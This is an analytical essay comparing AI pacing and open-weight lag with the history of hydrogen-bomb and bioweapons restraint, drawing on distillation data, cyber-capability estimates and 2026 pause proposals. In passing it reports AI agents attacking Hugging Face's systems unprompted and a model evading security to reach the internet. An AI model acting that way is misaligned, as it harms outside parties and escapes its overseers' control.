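DeepSeek was in much the same position as the Soviet theorists in early 1954. It had published GRPO, the training method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. So DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's release which of its own ideas to pursue hardest. Without o1, DeepSeek might have reached the same result later, but no one outside the company can say how much later.

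DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, so the next follower had much less to work out. By contrast, Soviet scientists did not publish their two-stage design in 1954, and other countries had to rediscover it.

R1 may also have been further from o1 than its scores suggested, since a follower can match a leader's test scores some time before its models are as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that later open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), are the first that can do many of the tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

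### Papers, people and copying

Developers also learn from published research and from hiring each other's staff. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to work from.

Epoch AI doubts that this kind of learning can make up for a large difference in computing power. Chinese and open-weight developers often have about a tenth as much as the leading American companies. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Knowledge also flows from poorer developers to richer ones, since large American companies read poorer developers' papers and researchers move in both directions.

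Followers' use of computing power also suggests that copying takes a great deal of work. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of theirs on experiments than on training their final models. If they could simply adopt the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

### Distillation through paid access

Distillation gives a follower more than news or papers can, because the follower trains on answers from the leader's own model. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek. Google has complained too, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one party sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked.

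These claims come from companies that would benefit from tighter restrictions on their rivals, and outsiders cannot easily check them. But distillation certainly works. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the best of them got most of the way to R1's scores:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
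| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation does not take much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller, but probably could not close it. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its strongest models to itself or offering them only to selected customers.

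Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, gives the main reply to the American companies. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it by training it much more extensively on practical tasks, with what it called "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". Lambert points out that no one can distil the systems needed for such training at scale. He credits Z.ai's skill and its close ties to Tsinghua University.

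Lambert accepts that distillation helps. He mentions recent research showing that simple methods can extract the hidden reasoning of leading models, and he thinks Chinese companies could use these methods on a large scale. He is puzzled that American companies have not fixed this faster and have instead asked the government for help. He describes another channel, the trade in training material. American data companies sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same practice tasks as their American rivals.

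A spy can pass on a plan that does not work, as Fuchs did, but a follower that uses distillation collects answers from a model that already works. The leader also opens this channel itself, because a company that sells access to its model has to let customers see what the model can do.

### The falling cost of a given capability

A follower can also reach a capability simply because the capability now requires less computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less before. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, and beats it on many tests.

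The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the prices of models on hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model with similar skills, cost $6.12. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which partly reflect what companies choose to charge.

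Falling cost supports premise 3 only if the leader causes it. Better chips would make models cheaper even if no developer learned anything from another, but when a leader discovers a more efficient method and followers adopt it, the leader has helped lower their costs. Much of the fall probably comes from both, and we cannot separate their effects using price figures.

### How far open-weight models trail

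The best-known general estimate of the open-weight lag is Epoch AI's, from May 2026. Epoch found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11) on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In October 2025 it had put the average lag at three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available. It measured the lag as the time since the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that open-weight model. The open-weight model met this generous standard if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

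Epoch AI gives two reasons why even four months might understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. And closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it also notes that tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores.

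Hacking skills are easier to interpret than a general index, because they are closer to a specific danger. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate combines two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which range from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.
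- **Simulated attacks.** Each model tried to work through a 32-step attack on a model company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks, because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall when it plans poorly, not only when it hacks poorly. The simulated networks also had no human defenders. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated their ability slightly. It warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

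Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at the time of its release. It did not estimate the lag in months.

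Comparing release dates may also understate the American companies' private lead. Lambert thinks that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, part of the apparent closeness comes from the time the American companies spend on testing.

### If the leaders halved their pace

How much a leader's restraint would slow its followers depends on where their progress comes from. Suppose the frontier gains 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month, and followers trail by four months, or 5 points. Leaders start at 160 and followers at 155. The leaders halve their pace for a year.

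If followers only inherit capability from the leaders, they always have what the leaders had four months earlier. The slowdown therefore doesn't affect them for the first four months, and they end the year at 165, 5 points lower than they would have without it.

If followers advance entirely on their own, they keep gaining 1.25 points a month, catch the leaders after eight months, and finish the year 2.5 points ahead.

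Gan's equation allows for a case in between. If half of the followers' initial progress is their own and half comes from copying, then each month their own research adds 0.625 points and copying closes an eighth of the gap.

| Month | Leaders at half pace | Followers that only inherit | Followers that do half the work | Followers that advance on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
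| 4 | 162.5 | 160 | 159.5 | 160 |
| 8 | 165 | 162.5 | 163.2 | 165 |
| 12 | 167.5 | 165 | 166.4 | 170 |

In the middle case, the followers end the year 3.6 points lower than they would have without the slowdown, and only about one point behind the leaders. By slowing down, the leaders delay the spread of dangerous capability but lose most of their lead.

The best evidence that followers inherit capability from leaders is that the lag between them has stayed steady. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose only from three months to four, although the followers had about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. They probably could not have kept so close without help. The rush of reasoning models after o1 and the evidence that distillation works are also consistent with inheritance.

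GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that followers can advance on their own. It appeared in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and according to Z.ai all its gains came from further training of the same base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that had only inherited its abilities from another model should not outscore it. But one test is weak evidence that a follower has overtaken a leader, and GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen tests.

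Axios also reports that Chinese companies were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases for safety reasons. This evidence doesn't show which of the two cases in the worked example holds. The American companies were delaying releases and may not have slowed their research. Even if they had, followers that only inherited capability would have carried on as before for about four months.

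The least plausible part of the worked example is that the followers pass the leaders after eight months and continue at the same speed. Epoch AI points out that copying methods and distilling models can help a follower catch up, but only its own innovations can take it past the frontier. With a tenth of the computing power, a follower would probably slow down as it ran out of things to copy. The middle case therefore seems more likely than either extreme, though none of these sources measures what share of the followers' progress is their own. Halving the pace for a year would probably delay followers by some months at most.

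### Copies that nobody can recall

British scientists were still a long way from having a hydrogen bomb when they understood its principle. Britain needed reactors and a plutonium plant at Windscale, an enrichment plant at Capenhurst, and a remote Pacific island for its tests. By the end of the 1950s, its Atomic Energy Authority employed nearly 41,000 people. Each additional bomb required more scarce material. Even a complete set of plans therefore gave a country only a head start on a long industrial project.

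Training a model may have cost a great deal, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who downloads them needs only enough computing power to run the finished model. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and said it would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. By mid-October the model was the top open-weight system on Epoch AI's cyber index. Later that month, researchers at Epoch AI reported that it could turn Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

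A government can dismantle its bombs, and another government can sometimes verify this, but Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.3 because it does not know who has copies or where they are. AISI notes that developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor how people use them or ban those who misuse them, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. The leader's restraint can delay the next release but does not affect models that people have already downloaded. AISI therefore describes the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare by fixing the weaknesses that the best closed models can already find, before an open-weight model catches up.

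## Proposals to hold back, alone or together

Premise 4 is that the rival would match the leader's restraint, or at least would not exploit it. Whether this is true depends partly on the kind of restraint the leader chooses. The leader can stop without conditions, promise to stop if others do, or offer talks and carry on if they fail. American officials considered all three options for the hydrogen bomb, and people who want to slow AI now propose much the same ones.

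### Offers to the Soviet Union

The majority of the General Advisory Committee wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super, without requiring anything of the Soviet Union. The committee also recommended a public statement that would name deuterium as the main source of energy, leave out tritium and the method of ignition, and explain that nobody could explore the weapon without firing one. Any reader would then have known that a test would show a country was exploring the weapon.

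Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build hydrogen bombs. To verify it, they relied on detection from a distance, which could reveal only tests. A signatory could have spent years on theory, made tritium and even assembled a device without outsiders finding out. In practice the pledge would have worked as a test ban, much like the one Bundy later wished someone had proposed. It is unclear what the United States would have done if Moscow had refused. The committee's main report describes a commitment conditional on the Soviet response, but the annex Fermi and Rabi signed contains no such condition.

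In a statement attached to *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the Commission's memorandum to Truman, Gordon Dean explained the secret approach to the Kremlin that he and Strauss favoured. The United States would say that it did not wish to build the weapon and ask for immediate talks on controlling all weapons of mass destruction. If the Soviet government refused, Washington would publish an account of its efforts and could then go ahead with the weapon. Moscow would have had to accept far more than a pledge about one weapon, and Dean thought the prospect of agreement was "not good". Because the approach would have delayed the United States only briefly, it was as much a preparation for building the Super as an alternative to it. Smyth objected to this kind of bargaining. He did not want the threat of an American Super hanging over negotiations, or the American position to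 depend on any particular Soviet act.

A panel of State Department consultants chaired by Oppenheimer made another attempt in 1952. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the CIA's deputy director, and Bundy was its secretary. By then American scientists had a design they expected to work and had scheduled the Mike test for 1 November. The panel advised postponing it and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test. Its members thought a successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, give Soviet leaders an urgent reason to match it, and scatter debris that might reveal the design. Bush also thought it wrong to hold the test days before a presidential election, because the next president would have to live with the result.

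Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and break it when it was ready. The objection is serious because a test ban stops the leader once it needs to test, while the follower can keep working up to the same point. But the Americans could have kept their own device ready to fire, so a Soviet violation might have ended their lead without leaving them far behind. Nitze also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement, but it did not. In October the National Security Council dismissed the panel's proposal, which Truman never saw, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

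### Warnke's trial

Paul C. Warnke made a more modest proposal in 1975, partly as an experiment. His grandson, the younger Warnke, describes a "process of matching restraint" made up of informal steps instead of a treaty. The United States would suspend many of its programmes for new strategic weapons. If the Soviet Union then froze its own build-up, the United States would take further steps. Otherwise, it could resume the programmes.

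The politics of the time worked against restraint. To win Senate approval for the 1972 arms agreement, the Nixon administration had accepted a large programme of new weapons. President Carter made Warnke his chief arms negotiator in 1977 and cancelled the B-1 bomber that year, but the United States kept developing cruise missiles and a new submarine-launched missile. The Soviet build-up of those years is therefore a poor test of Warnke's idea, although Harold Brown's remark about it has become a standard argument against restraint.

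| Proposal | What the Soviet Union would have had to do | How cheating would have shown | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 1949 | Nothing | There was no promise to break, but a test would reveal a Soviet programme | A possible Soviet lead |
| Fermi and Rabi, 1949 | Join a public pledge | Only through a test | A possible Soviet lead, until the first test |
| Dean and Strauss, 1949 | Start talks on all weapons of mass destruction | A refusal would be obvious, but breaches of a later agreement might need inspectors to find | A short delay |
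| Consultants, 1952 | Not test | Through a test | The advantage of testing first |
| Warnke, 1975 | Freeze its strategic build-up | Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside | Later delivery of new weapons |

### Two American halts

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. About six weeks later, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

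Kennedy's halt was only one reason for the treaty. He announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so they gave up little by stopping, and the Cuban missile crisis that October had frightened both leaders. The two countries also settled for a limited treaty that left out underground tests, because these were hard to tell from earthquakes and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

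The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had already halted nuclear testing once, in November 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and within a few months had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have prepared them during the halt, much as Nitze had predicted in 1952. The violation was obvious at once, but the United States needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs remembered this in 1963 and supported Kennedy's treaty only on condition that the country stayed ready to resume testing.

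In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued for this on the grounds that biological weapons were cheap, and that by developing them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. His argument resembled Oppenheimer's of 1949.

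At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected and described the programme in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

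A treaty followed the American halt in both cases, so the presence of a treaty cannot explain the difference. The condition on Kennedy's promise, which Nixon's lacked, cannot be the whole explanation either, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had made its own promise, which it broke.

The best explanation is that cheating was visible in only one case. An explosion in the atmosphere sends debris across borders, whereas a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and a country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

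Soviet motives also mattered. The Soviet Union gave up little in 1963, since it could still test underground, but it decided to expand its biological programme just after genetic engineering had opened new possibilities. Soviet officials may also have misread the American decision. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. If so, the renunciation failed to reassure them, even though it was unconditional and genuine.

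It is difficult to show that Nixon's decision made the Soviet programme larger. Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s, and new discoveries would have tempted Soviet leaders anyway. The Soviet Union did not match American restraint, but it never gained an advantage that the United States could not answer with nuclear weapons. The weaker half of premise 4, that the rival does not gain enough to endanger the side that held back, therefore held despite a very large violation.

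### Proposals to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter Amodo, they asked the American government to support work on tools that would let people deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down.

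Dario Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers without being told to. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take control of computers across the internet. He had seen no point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

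Amodei proposed three steps, which ask different things of rivals:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access to its staff, systems and training, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

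Companies cannot easily take the second step by themselves, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026) offered legal advice on the subject. On the third step, Amodei warned that a country might secretly ignore an agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

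OpenAI matched the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. But evaluators only make it possible to check promises, and a company that admits them can still develop models as fast as before. The access may also be narrower than the companies promised. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the pledge excellent but says the companies had not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

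Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A general slowdown tends to preserve companies' ranking, so the leader has less to lose from it than the others. A rival might therefore suspect the offer, even if Amodei is right about the danger. Soviet officials made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb.

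Meta and the White House opposed a general slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump said in September that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, but the White House soon published an accord with leading companies that recommended steps similar to Amodei's first one. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns without a general agreement.

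The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited the United States in September. These could help the two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they do not limit what either country builds.

### Who slowed down

OpenAI slowed down first, after failures of its own. It paused some training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the September pause had hurt its competitive position. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal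 tests. These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while, but OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models and did not ask a rival to stop in return.

Google kept releasing models, rolling out four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, which helped it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) describes an interview in which Google's head of AI, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero". Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* quotes him as saying that people were prepared to change platforms when they saw something that worked better, which is the commercial risk of holding back. Google probably did not speed up because others had slowed, since it must have begun work on these models before then, but its newer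 models were on sale while OpenAI's remained unreleased.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until at least January. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it got better at spotting misuse, and it barred any new frontier model from helping with research on later models for 14 days. Amodei wanted Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

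UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the pause, which would make up for part of the delay. But the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These transfers are a more convincing sign of restraint than the delay.

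Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems could surpass human abilities, and common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Their proposal concerned future systems, and they considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

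By early December, no major developer had publicly slowed down because a rival had. This is weak evidence about what rivals will eventually do, because Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November and competitors had only a few days to respond. Anthropic also had not presented the delay as an offer to them. Chinese companies had more time to respond to the September proposals but showed no sign of holding back. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

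### How much time the leader has

Amodei has estimated that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These gaps limit how long a company can hold back alone without losing its lead. If a company led its American rivals by three months and they did not slow down, two six-week delays would leave it about a week ahead. Four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead over China.

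These figures fit badly with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If Chinese developers advanced at their own speed, they would reach the dangerous capabilities within that time whatever American companies did. An American slowdown can gain a year or two only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because its developers depend on American progress.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to build on. If so, restraint is safer than the size of the American lead alone suggests. The paper recommends starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later.

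Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic has also argued for tighter controls and for stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, so that democracies can secure a large lead by 2028. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese officials may see a request to slow down together as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, and measures that widen the lead could make them less willing to agree.

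### What can replace a test explosion

A hydrogen bomb had to explode before its builders could be sure it worked, but an AI developer can test a model in private. The United Nations (2025) explains in a science brief that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

Inspectors would need to find the large computing sites, make sure that a known site was not secretly training a large model, and confirm that published test results were genuine. Finding the sites is the easiest part, because thousands of chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, because a company can use the same ones to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. AI therefore falls somewhere between the two American halts,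 since a site is as visible as a nuclear test but the work inside it is as easy to disguise as work in a biological laboratory. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let developers build very dangerous systems on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors no large site to watch.

Published models show what a developer could do some months earlier, but not what it is training now or using privately, so they reveal violations late. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps a new model out of its research for 14 days, which is why Amodei puts the evaluators first. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators inside companies may work for American developers under one government, but China and the United States would each have to accept much more intrusive monitoring than either did in 1963.

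Open release can also undermine an agreement to hold back. Suppose three American companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level, and an open-weight developer outside the agreement is six months behind. If it keeps advancing, it reaches that level in about six months and publishes its model. Customers can then run a comparable model themselves instead of buying access from the three companies, and anyone who wants to misuse the capability has it too. The developer's next release may go beyond the limit, and the three companies would then have to choose between resuming development and falling behind.

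France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their tests spread fallout but did not give other countries a bomb, so the three original signatories could tolerate them. The parties to an AI agreement could not tolerate outsiders so easily, because a developer that published the weights of a model above the limit could not take them back. The agreement would need to include every developer close to the limit and restrict the publication of weights as well as training.
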